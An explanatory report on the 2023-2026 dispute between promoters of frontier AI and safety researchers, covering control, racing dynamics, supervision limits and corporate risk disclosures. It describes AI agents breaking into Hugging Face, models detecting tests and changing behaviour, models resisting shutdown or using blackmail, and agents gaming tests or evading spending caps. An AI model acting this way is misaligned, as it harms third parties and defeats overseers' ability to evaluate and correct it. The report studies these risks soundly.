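# The divide between the promotion of advanced AI and researchers' warnings that its capability is outpacing control

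## Who promotes advanced AI, who warns about it, and what they disagree on

Since 2023, companies and many politicians have promoted advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of economic growth, scientific progress and national strength, while many of the researchers who study its safety have warned that AI systems are gaining power faster than anyone is learning to control them. The argument is mostly about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text and other data and can write, answer questions or produce working software. In September 2026, the two companies with the most capable models were OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, according to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026).

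Much of the recent worry is about AI agents. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent works on a task for a long time without a person supervising it.

### Capability, alignment, control and safeguards

Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to book her the cheapest flight to her sister's wedding. Capability is what the model can do when it tries: whether it can search the airlines, compare fares, fill in the forms and pay. Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend. If the agent buys a very cheap ticket that lands after the ceremony, it is capable enough and poorly aligned. (Company announcements often use "alignment" for the work of getting there. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) glosses it as a process, that of making systems behave in line with human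 values and intent.)

Control is the ability of people to predict, direct, restrict and stop an AI system. Someone using an AI agent to shop has control if they can see what it is about to buy, tell it to look again, and cancel before the money leaves their account. Safeguards are measures that limit harm without relying on the model's own aims. A spending cap on the user's bank card is a safeguard because it works the same way whether the agent's aims are good or bad. For frontier models, the equivalents are misuse filters, monitoring and restricted access.

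A badly aligned agent can still be kept under control. If it has a low spending cap, for example, it may do very little damage. Good alignment, however, may not be enough for control. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI's leaders argue that even a system designed to follow instructions could become hard to control once people can no longer understand its decisions. Higher capability can make an agent both more useful and harder to control, because an agent that is better at booking flights may also be better at finding a way round its spending cap.

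Most of the feared disasters involve either human misuse or loss of control, which Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?* treats separately. Misuse means that a person uses a capable model to do something terrible, such as designing a virus. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them. The usual example is a machine that is told to make paper clips and turns everything on Earth, including people, into them. Brumfiel (2026), in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, admitted that this sounds silly but saw a likeness to the break-in that OpenAI's agents carried out in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a software platform. The distinction matters for policy because a filter that refuses questions about viruses helps against a malicious user but does little about an agent with bad aims of its own.

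### The groups

The companies that build frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, have the most obvious reason to promote them. Chip makers such as Nvidia sell these companies the processors used to train the models, and investors have supplied hundreds of billions of dollars. Promoters also have reasons beyond profit for moving quickly, which Liu (2026) summarizes in *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练* (roughly, "warning that AI may escape control while continuing to train it"). They argue that stronger AI could improve medicine, research and productivity and help researchers build better safety tools, and that early limits would give the advantage to competitors who accept fewer constraints.

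Elected officials are on both sides, and their party is a poor guide to what they will say. President Donald Trump has stressed that America must win the AI race against China. According to TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, he has signed executive orders to limit regulation by the states and has favoured voluntary pre-release checks of frontier models by US intelligence agencies over an industry-wide mandate. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, accused Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei of wanting "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American driver-licensing offices known for slow bureaucracy. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, answered that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Yet in September 2026 the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the pro-Trump activist Steve Bannon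 both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, and by Brumfiel's account both talked about AI going rogue.

The safety researchers are few. Goldstein, in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, puts their number at about 1,100 worldwide. He does not explain how anyone counted, so it is best to take the figure as an order of magnitude. They work in quite different places:

- Inside the companies. Evan Hubinger, for example, leads research at Anthropic on steering and controlling future systems, and has publicly put the risk of human extinction from AI over the next decade above 10%.
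- In universities. Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Stuart Russell in Berkeley are the best known.
- In bodies that test models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, founded. The UK AI Security Institute does similar work as part of the British government.
- In groups that campaign as well as study. Examples are the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

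METR, an outside evaluator, can examine unreleased models because companies let it in. This access means it knows a good deal more than most academics, but it depends on the companies' permission. People also often move between AI companies and evaluators. In September 2026, Liu reports, Josh Engels of Google DeepMind and Joe Benton, who had led a safety team at Anthropic, both left for METR. Paul Christiano is even harder to classify as either an industry insider or a critic. He helped invent one of the main techniques behind ChatGPT, led safety work at the US government's AI agency until 2026, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In lectures in November 2026, speaking for himself and not for the Foundation, he put the chance of an AI takeover at about even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers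 finally sounds the alarm*).

The last group thinks the promoters and the alarmed researchers both exaggerate what AI can do. The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru are early members. Their 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots", written with two colleagues, argued that fluent text tempts people to credit language models with an understanding they lack. Oren Etzioni, founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, said in The Seattle Times' 2023 article *How could AI destroy humanity?* that "hypothetical" was a polite word for talk of existential risk. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the danger of an unstoppable takeover is overblown and worries more about a few companies controlling what people read and hear. TVW describes other sceptics who add that doomsday talk distracts from harms already under way and could produce rules that favour large firms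 over small ones.

The criticism that AI systems are too weak to matter has become much less convincing. In 2023 The Seattle Times pointed out that some systems could barely add and subtract, and that early agents got stuck in endless loops. By late 2026 Anthropic was claiming that one of its models had designed quantum circuits that in some cases beat published designs by a factor of ten or more. But LeCun's worry about concentrated control doesn't depend on the systems being weak, and if anything it becomes stronger as the models improve.

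### The two statements of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by January 2023 more than 100 million people were using it, Murray (2023) writes. In March OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4. Most accounts of the present dispute begin with two documents, the first of which appeared days after GPT-4.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It described a race to build digital minds that "not even their creators" could understand, predict or reliably control. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and the letter called on governments to impose one if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts were to write shared safety rules,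 which outside auditors would check. The letter also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and legal liability for harm. OpenAI had written that at some point independent review might be important before the training of future systems began, and the signatories replied that this point had come.

The letter explicitly did not demand a stop to AI, though people sometimes remember it that way. It closes with the hope of a long "AI summer" in which society enjoys the benefits of the systems it already has. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, but no major laboratory paused. Musk, who was among the signatories, launched xAI the same year.

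The second document, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, is a single sentence declaring that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it. So did Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who headed three companies building the technology. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says that its staff confirmed signatories by email or personal contact. It also notes that no leaders of Meta had signed.

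Reporters immediately questioned why people who sell AI would sign such a statement. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) ran under a headline asking whether it was a marketing ploy. The suspicion has some basis, since warning that a product might end the world implies that the product is very powerful. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, gave another explanation in NPR's *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026). He compared superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field, to the ring of power in *The Lord of the Rings*. A company sees a rival reaching for the ring, decides it cannot stop the rival, and concludes that it should get there first and do the job safely. Coxon thinks this reasoning gambles with other people's lives,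 but he does not think it is insincere.

We can't tell from the signatures which explanation is right, or whether both are. Promotion and warning share the premise that AI will be enormously powerful, and anybody who believes it can honestly do both. Amodei, for example, has written one essay on the hopes and another, *The Adolescence of Technology*, on the dangers. The May statement was also easy to sign because it named no action, deadline or responsible party, whereas following the March letter would have set a laboratory back six months. The May statement is good evidence that the heads of laboratories were willing to speak of extinction in public, but it provides little evidence of what they would give up to prevent it.

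### What they disagree on

By late 2026, many of these people agreed that frontier AI was dangerous but disagreed about what to do. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW that superintelligence built with current methods "would go catastrophically wrong", which comes close to saying nobody should build it. Christiano would probably slow down now, so that security and governance are good enough for the world to slow down later, when it matters. Amodei, in a November essay, rejected a stop as "both infeasible and undesirable" and asked for a slower pace. Trump prioritizes the AI race. They disagree partly about values, such as how much risk is worth taking for a cure for cancer, but probably more about facts nobody has established, such as how long the safety work will take and what rivals would do in the meantime.

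People usually call this problem a "widening gap," but they mean different things by it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, used the phrase for the distance between what models can do and people's ability to control them. It could also describe the distance between the public accounts of those who promote advanced AI and those who warn about it. This section therefore needs evidence on three separate questions: whether capability is outpacing control, whether the two public accounts are moving apart, and whether either account affects governments.

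To tell whether the public accounts of AI are moving apart, one has to compare what the same companies, politicians and researchers said at different dates. An alarming quotation from 2026 proves little by itself, because there were alarming quotations in 2023 too.

To tell whether control is falling behind capability, one needs to measure both over the same period, but most of the available figures cover only capability. For example, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate does not cover whether Anthropic's safety work had also sped up.

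The European Union, California and New York have all passed rules for developers of advanced AI since 2023, but this isn't enough to show that warnings changed policy, because incidents, elections and lobbying also influence lawmakers. Stronger evidence would be a decision that would have gone differently if nobody had spoken up.

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. The two sides' accounts could move closer together while control got worse. On 30 November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI published essays that echoed much of what safety researchers had been saying, but a pessimist would say they did so because things had got worse. The accounts could also drift apart while systems stayed manageable, with advertising getting louder and campaigners angrier. Governments could do nothing while control fell behind, or legislate heavily against a danger that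 later turned out to be small.

### Dates for orientation

- 22 March 2023: the Future of Life Institute publishes its letter asking for a six-month pause.
- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety publishes the one-sentence statement on extinction.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, in a series that later hosts rename.
- 22 September 2025: the Future of Life Institute gives this date for a new statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.
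- July 2026: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face.
- September 2026: Coxon resigns, Amodei calls for slower development, and OpenAI pauses the training of its most powerful models.
- 3 November 2026: the United States holds midterm elections.
- 19 November 2026: Anthropic's shares begin trading after a sale that raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record according to ABC News.
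- 30 November 2026: Anthropic delays training its next model, and OpenAI's leaders propose limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.
- December 2026: Anthropic's delay continues, with January as the earliest date for training to begin.

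## Arguments that control will fall behind, and arguments that it will keep up

Few statistics measure control directly, so people who expect it to fall behind capability rely heavily on theory. They argue that competition rewards developers who skimp on safety, that supervisors cannot check work they do not understand, and that AI that helps build AI will shorten the time between models. These arguments do not depend on one another. For example, a developer with no rivals would still have to supervise a model that knew more than its staff.

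### Competition between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the argument from competition a simple mathematical form. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, however careful the other teams were.

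Suppose one team has capability 0.6, the other has 0.5, and both choose safety of 0.5. The scores are 0.1 and 0, so the stronger team wins and the risk of disaster is 50%. The weaker team can overtake it by cutting safety below 0.4. At 0.39 its score is 0.11, and the risk rises to 61%.

Whether the weaker team wants to do this depends on how much it minds losing, which the model represents as "enmity", *e*. Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If enmity is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and the weaker team may as well take its 39% chance. If enmity is only 0.1, letting a half-safe rival win is worth 0.45, which beats 0.39, so the weaker team does better to keep its precautions.

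After the weaker team cuts its safety to 0.39, the stronger team can go back in front by cutting its own to 0.48. The weaker team can respond, and the cuts continue until it gains nothing by following. Armstrong and his co-authors show that, when the teams know each other's capabilities, this happens once the stronger team's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, safety ends up at 0.1 and the risk of disaster at 90%. The stronger team still wins, so the race's only effect is to raise the risk from 50% to 90%. If enmity were 0.5, the risk would be 80%. At 0.1 or below, the leader could keep complete safety.

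Less intuitively, risk can rise when teams know more about their own and each other's capability. Suppose that chance sets each team's capability somewhere between 0 and 1, and that enmity is 1. For two teams, the formulas give an average risk of 50% if nobody knows any team's capability (including their own) and 67% if everybody knows everything. For five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%. Teams that know nothing all settle on the same level of precaution, whereas a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts precautions much further. This complicates the usual view that publishing test results is responsible. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can hinder the trust that teams need for an agreement, which could take them out of the race altogether. They also suggest merging teams and favouring research paths on which risk-taking brings little advantage.

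The authors assume that the first AI will be decisive and that precautions slow a team down. The result weakens if either assumption fails. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *AI arms race* objected that teams need some safety for their AI to be effective in the real world at all, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model. Both changes would set a minimum for *s*, though neither guarantees a high one.

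There may also be less of a race than people think. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that rivalry between the United States and China could push both into a "race to the bottom" on safety, but they don't think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American government that drops precautions to beat China could provoke China into racing.

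### Supervising work that people do not understand

A woman who hires a translator for a language she can't read can tell whether the English is fluent, but not whether it is accurate. If she pays a bonus for each translation she likes, she will get fluent translations that may or may not be accurate.

Developers who train AI by reinforcement learning are in a similar position. They reward outputs that score well so that the model produces more of them, but they can reward only what they or their automatic tests can judge. As models take on harder work, reviewers are able to judge less of it. Training then favours work that looks right, and reviewers are badly placed to notice when it is wrong.

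A second problem, according to Rendall and colleagues, is that rewards shape what a system does without determining why it does it. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training but different behaviour in use. Testing may miss this because frontier systems can frequently tell when they are being tested and sometimes adjust their behaviour, so a clean test result is weaker evidence than it looks. Rendall and colleagues compare humans controlling a superintelligence determined to thwart its owners to small children controlling an adult.

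The argument that control will fall behind has a weak premise, which is that reviewers must understand work in order to check it. Checking is often easier than doing. People can follow proofs they could never have found, and they can run tests to see whether software works. Developers can also use one model to check another, although two models with similar training may share the same faults. So the argument is strongest where checking is hard, as with long-range strategy, open-ended research, or the question of how a model would behave if nobody were watching.

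The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reconstruct his reasoning from a podcast interview. Controlling such a system permanently would be like writing the most complex software ever with no bugs and keeping it bug-free for a century or more, while the system modified itself. Nobody has done anything like this. But this shows only that nobody can guarantee safety. The same is true of aeroplanes and nuclear plants, and a risk that isn't zero may still be tiny. His argument depends mostly on a further premise, that people would get no second chance after a failure.

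### AI that builds better AI

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build more capable successors with less and less human work. Rendall and colleagues describe several ways the loop could reinforce itself. Better models speed up AI engineering, help design better chips and produce them in bulk, and attract money for the next round through their success.

If a developer needs twelve months to build a successor to its current model, and each new model halves the time needed for the next, the intervals are twelve months, six, three, one and a half, and so on, and their total never reaches 24 months. If a proper safety review takes four months, it fits into the first two intervals but not the third, so control falls behind even though nobody has been careless.

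The argument against the loop uses the same arithmetic. If each round of improvements is also twice as hard to find as the last, a model that works twice as fast still needs twelve months to find them, and progress doesn't accelerate. It accelerates only if AI's help with research grows faster than the difficulty does. Physical limits matter too, since even a brilliant chip design takes time to manufacture. Rendall and his co-authors take the loop seriously, but they admit that forecasts are highly uncertain and refer readers to David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) as possibly one of the strongest replies.

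Control could fall behind even if the loop doesn't run away. Two or three quick generations would leave no time for the review, even if a long plateau followed.

### Safety as something customers pay for

One reply to the race argument is that buyers want products that work. An airline whose planes crash loses passengers, so it doesn't want to gain speed at the expense of safety. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) cites aviation and self-driving cars as industries in which the market has rewarded safety, and social media as one in which it has not. The difference is that it is easy to see whose car hit a pedestrian but very hard to show which app made a teenager miserable.

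This is a good argument about the failures customers notice. A firm that buys a coding agent will complain if the code crashes. It is much less likely to notice that the agent has learned to satisfy the tests without doing the job, which brings back the supervision problem. Markets also do little to protect third parties such as Hugging Face, which had not bought the OpenAI agents that broke into it in July 2026. And market pressure depends on customers being able to switch suppliers after a failure, which they could not do after a catastrophe that killed them.

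### AI as normal technology

The best-known general reply to fears of superintelligence is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They predicted that AI's transformative effects would take decades and that people and organizations would stay in control throughout. They use "normal" to mean that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity.

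"AI as Normal Technology" argues that a new capability takes a long time to change anything. Somebody must turn the model into a product, individuals must learn to use it, and organizations and laws must adapt. Each stage limits how fast AI can spread, and a more capable model doesn't remove those limits. A restatement of the thesis in September 2025, in a newsletter renamed after the essay, included figures on how slowly people were adopting AI. Almost a year after "thinking" models arrived in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. In one survey, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures are old by the standards of the field, but in 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson quoted the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI still couldn't do any job from 2022 from end to end.

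Their safety argument is separate, and they say a reader can accept either argument without the other. They hold that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this needs no scientific breakthrough and "doesn't even seem particularly hard". In their view, the limits on an AI system can and should lie outside it, like the spending cap on the flight-booking agent's bank card, so that the system cannot escape them by improving its own design. For the same reason, they don't expect recursive self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, which they consider either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition.

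The critics mostly attack the safety argument. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six theses, including that adoption will be slow, that progress has speed limits and that AI can be controlled without being aligned. It comes from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack writer oliviahelens grants that adoption will be slow but rejects the claim that control needs no technical breakthrough. A more capable agent may get around the spending cap.

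In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge a limit to their slow-adoption argument, which is that an attacker does not have to wait for organizations to adopt anything. They therefore rely on resilience to deal with misuse, meaning many defences spread across society instead of one restriction on who may have the technology. Restrictions on nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because enriched uranium is hard to get. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck and that hostile states can match the best models within months.

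Another limit seems more serious. In the 2025 restatement they wrote that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, so they worry less about the speed of development. But OpenAI was still evaluating the agents when they broke into Hugging Face. One incident doesn't refute a thesis about decades, but it shows that harm can reach outsiders before anyone has adopted a product.

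They also expect that if they are wrong, they will be wrong about their whole view, because its parts depend on one another. They think they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved. In September 2025 they thought the AI community was nowhere close to achieving it. A year later Rendall and colleagues wrote that its early stages were arguably already visible, because coding agents were doing so much of the work of AI engineering.

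### LeCun's doubts

Yann LeCun's best-known objection is that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, however large developers make them. If he is right, arguments about superintelligence are much less urgent, at least until somebody finds a better method. Continued progress counts against any version of this view that predicted an early halt, but it doesn't settle whether the models will stop short of human level. Even if they do, an agent can get out of control without matching people at everything.

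LeCun also thinks society could cope with stronger systems, whatever method produced them. In the interview that Koçak and colleagues analyse, he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and each new danger to prompt a countermeasure, as has happened with earlier technologies. If a hostile AI tries to persuade someone of something, he expects that person's own AI assistant, at least as smart as the attacker, to block it like a spam filter. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for any single actor to keep a decisive lead.

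Yampolskiy's premise about second chances is the obvious reply, because a contest between attack and defence continues only if the defender survives each round. This defence also relies on alignment having worked, since the assistant must act in its owner's interests. If LeCun is right about breakthroughs, one company is less likely to dominate, but in the race model a small lead reduces safety.

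### Using AI for safety research

If AI speeds up all research, it should speed up safety research too. In the example of the shrinking intervals, the four-month review would take two months with the next model's help, then one, and would always fit within the interval. Faster progress in capability therefore causes control to fall behind only if safety work speeds up less.

There are reasons to expect AI to speed up safety work less than capability work. Developers can easily measure capability by giving a model problems with known answers, and AI is good at improving whatever people can easily measure. Some safety work can be measured this way, such as finding software flaws or questions that get past a misuse filter. Other safety work, such as establishing what a model is really aiming at, has no known answers to check against. People would also have to trust a model in order to rely on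 its research into whether models are trustworthy. This circularity may be avoidable if weaker and better-understood models do the checking, and controlled tests of automated alignment research are beginning to show how far this works.

### Which premises could evidence settle?

Most of these premises are empirical, and some could be tested fairly directly:

- *Rivals cut safety to keep up.* One could compare how long developers test their models, and with what protections they release them, when a competitor is close and when it is not.
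- *Reviewers lose the ability to check.* Researchers could plant known errors in the work of successive models and count how many the reviewers catch.
- *The loop accelerates.* METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up is one reading. It would take several more, and a matching series for safety work, to show that control was losing ground.
- *Humans will stay competitive at some tasks.* Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The title of a 2026 preprint that Rendall and his co-authors cite, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, already sounds like trouble for the second prediction. But it is possible to out-persuade an expert without getting anyone to act against their own interests, so the test has to match the claim.

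The dispute also depends on whether people could permanently control a superintelligence, which nobody can test before one exists, and on how much risk is worth taking, which no experiment can determine.

### Two studies of the disagreement

Koçak and colleagues examined whether the two sides disagree about the testable part of the argument, using 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, released between 2018 and March 2026. Two language models independently broke what the guests said about AI risk into chains of reasoning, and a third merged the results. Each chain leads to a conclusion from premises of five types: facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. This produced 1,943 conclusions from 364 combinations of a guest and an episode.

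For existential risk, they paired optimistic chains of reasoning with pessimistic ones and identified where each pair diverged. Causal claims accounted for 40% of the root disagreements and forecasts for 26%, both well above what one would expect from how often such premises came up. Present facts accounted for only 19%, about half the expected share, and values for 11%. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They differ on whether capability will arrive slowly enough for safety measures to keep pace, and on whether people could recover from a failure. In debates about AI companions, more of the conflict was over values and what counts as a real relationship, but too few guests had discussed the subject for the difference to be statistically significant.

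This is encouraging, if true, because evidence can in principle shift forecasts and causal beliefs. The number of conclusions is large, but one host chose every guest. Language models sorted the conclusions and had to supply unstated premises for about three-quarters of them. Human coders checked a sample of thirty speakers. The recordings stop before the break-in at Hugging Face. The finding about facts also fits badly with Narayanan and Kapoor's experience of the debate. They complain that the camps can't even agree on how quickly people are adopting AI now, and that each side grows more certain of its own reading as evidence comes in.

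Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, found much deeper differences of value, but they were reading manifestos. They compared one text from each of three camps: *The Problem* (2025) by MIRI for existential risk, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by the investor Marc Andreessen for the accelerationists, who want faster development, and the research philosophy (2022) of Timnit Gebru's institute DAIR for critical scholars. They examined the future each text described, who gained and lost in it, how it portrayed science and technology, and how much choice it left to people. MIRI puts survival first and wants international limits on AI development. Andreessen treats growth as the source of everything good and regulators as an obstacle to it. DAIR wants technology to serve marginalized communities and people to be free to refuse harmful systems, even when those systems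 work.

Three texts can't show what three movements believe, and people write manifestos partly to sound unlike their opponents. Oldenburg and Papyshev also say that all three camps treat AI's path as predetermined and so narrow governments' choices. But by their own account, MIRI calls for a halt or strict limits and DAIR says that communities can reject the technology, which gives reason to doubt that all three see the path as fixed. A comparison of texts also can't show that the texts led any government to narrow its choices.

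The two studies are more compatible than they seem. Koçak and her co-authors studied people arguing about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and two people who both want to avoid one can disagree about little except whether and how it will happen. DAIR objects that this is the wrong argument to have, and a method that pairs optimists with pessimists on the same question will mostly miss that objection.

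## What AI companies tell customers, investors and the public

Annual reports are a good place to look for what companies say about AI when they aren't advertising. Although nobody can sue the writer of a manifesto for being wrong about the future, a publicly traded company can pay heavily for a false statement in its annual report. Researchers can also compare the reports from year to year.

### Annual reports

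American listed companies must file a yearly report, called a 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. One part describes the business, and another, "risk factors", describes what could go wrong with it. For *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched more than 30,000 of these filings for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risks rose from 4% in reports for 2020 to 43% in those for 2024, while the share that mentioned it as part of their business rose from 12% to nearly 25%. By 2024, about a quarter of all companies listed AI as a risk without describing it as part of their business.

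The researchers checked 385 keyword matches by hand, and only two were not about AI. Because a keyword search can't show what companies fear, they also read the AI passages in 50 filings for 2024, including those of the ten largest American technology firms. Most of the fears were about laws and competitors, such as the cost of complying with the European Union's AI Act or falling behind in the AI race. Companies also wrote about cyberattacks, fraud and biased systems. None of the 50 filings mentioned dangerous capabilities or job losses. The technology firms tended to describe the danger as coming from outside the company. Meta, for example, wrote that it might have no control over what third parties did with AI.

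Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, found a similar rise in Britain. They extracted every passage that contained an AI term from 9,821 annual reports by 1,362 companies. They used a language model to classify each passage as describing AI as a risk, as something the company used, or as neither. The share of reports that mentioned an AI risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, while the share that described using AI rose from 13.8% to 45.2%.

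They also graded how informative each passage was. They counted a sentence such as "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business" as boilerplate because it would fit into almost any company's report. A substantive passage had to explain how the harm could come about and what the company was doing in response, such as setting aside £5 million to bring three high-risk AI systems into line with the EU's AI Act by a certain date. Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports were graded substantive. That figure slightly understates how many contained substantive passages, because each report received the grade that most of its passages had earned. Even so, only seven reports in six years described any harm that AI had actually caused.

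In a test on 474 passages, the language model identified 97% of those that described a risk, but 18% of the passages it labelled as describing a risk did not. One person supplied the correct answers and revised some of them after seeing the model's, which may make the model look more accurate than it is. Still, errors of this size can't produce a fifteenfold rise.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, looked for specific AI risks instead of general mentions. They gathered 539 documents, including annual reports and published AI principles, from the world's 100 largest listed companies and 100 drawn at random from the next 900. A language model compared the relevant passages with a list of 24 risks, and people checked every result. The researchers estimate that 62% of the 1,000 largest companies acknowledge no AI risk (plausible range 54% to 70%). Among the top 100, 32%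 acknowledged none.

This is consistent with the American and British results. If 62% of companies acknowledge no risk, 38% acknowledge at least one, which is close to the 43% and 41% in the other two studies. The samples and definitions differ, so the match may be partly luck. Companies overall could be writing far more about AI risk than they used to while most of them still write nothing about it.

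The sample included 13 top-100 companies that develop general-purpose AI, such as Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. They acknowledged 8.1 of the 24 risks on average, compared with 2.9 for the top 100 as a whole. Eleven of the 13 mentioned discrimination, but only two mentioned misalignment. No company in the top 100 acknowledged that developers might race at the expense of safety, or that AI could concentrate power among its owners. An earlier panel of 272 AI risk experts had placed both among the most severe risks in the years to 2030. Overall, the researchers found no clear relationship between how severe the experts thought a risk was and how many companies mentioned it.

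The study's sample and timing limit what can be concluded from the developers' silence. The sample excludes OpenAI and Anthropic because neither had listed its shares when the researchers drew it in December 2025. The latest documents date from January and February 2026, months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The researchers asked the companies in June for corrections and missing documents, but only 16 replied.

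Companies now write about AI's dangers much more often than they did in 2020, but mostly about different dangers from those that safety researchers warn about.

### Disclosure as a legal defence

A shareholder who loses money can sue a company for hiding a risk, but this is much harder if the annual report disclosed it. Lawyers therefore have good reason to list everything that might conceivably go wrong, so a long list of risks is weak evidence that managers are very worried about them.

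The law also gives companies a reason to keep the list vague. If a company writes that a product makes a particular kind of mistake, anyone who sues over that mistake could use the statement as evidence. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that fear of liability may discourage companies from admitting technical faults. Companies therefore disclose general dangers much more readily than specific ones.

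The SEC has also warned companies against "AI-washing" (exaggerating what they do with AI) and has fined some for it. Some of the growth in risk language may reflect caution about regulators rather than about AI.

A 10-K covers risks to the company and its shares. If an AI system helped somebody start an epidemic, it would belong in the report because of the lawsuits, new regulation and lost sales. A company that discusses AI's dangers only in these terms may be indifferent to the public, or it may be doing what the form requires.

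In September 2026, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* raised the question of how lawyers for Anthropic and OpenAI would list the end of civilization as a risk factor. Anthropic's approach became public a few weeks later.

### Anthropic's share prospectus

A company selling shares to the public for the first time must publish a prospectus, which in the United States is part of a filing called an S-1. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. The website The State of AI had pointed out beforehand that this document would differ from Anthropic's earlier warnings because the company's officers and directors would have to sign it and four of the world's largest banks would back the sale.

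In a document for investors, Anthropic's founders wrote that to build AI is "to harness cognition itself", and they described cures for diseases and higher productivity in every part of the economy. The company defines its purpose as developing advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counted 42 uses of the phrase "Company Purpose", always capitalized, and noted that Anthropic says it cannot assure anyone that it will achieve that purpose. In a draft that Reuters saw before publication, the company argued that AI could reshape the economy more than industrialization, electricity and the internet had, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

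The dangers take up more room. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* put the risk factors at 93 of 335 pages. SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns Musk's xAI, had needed only 38 pages when it sold shares in June. Three of Anthropic's admissions bear directly on whether people can keep control of AI:

- Its models could develop so quickly that the company could not put adequate safety measures in place. Because the models now help with Anthropic's own research, progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".
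- Models could resist being shut down, or use blackmail to stay in operation, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. If a model helps to build its successor, it could also pass on flaws that are hard to find or repair.
- Models may notice that someone is testing them. Anthropic called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" in the draft.

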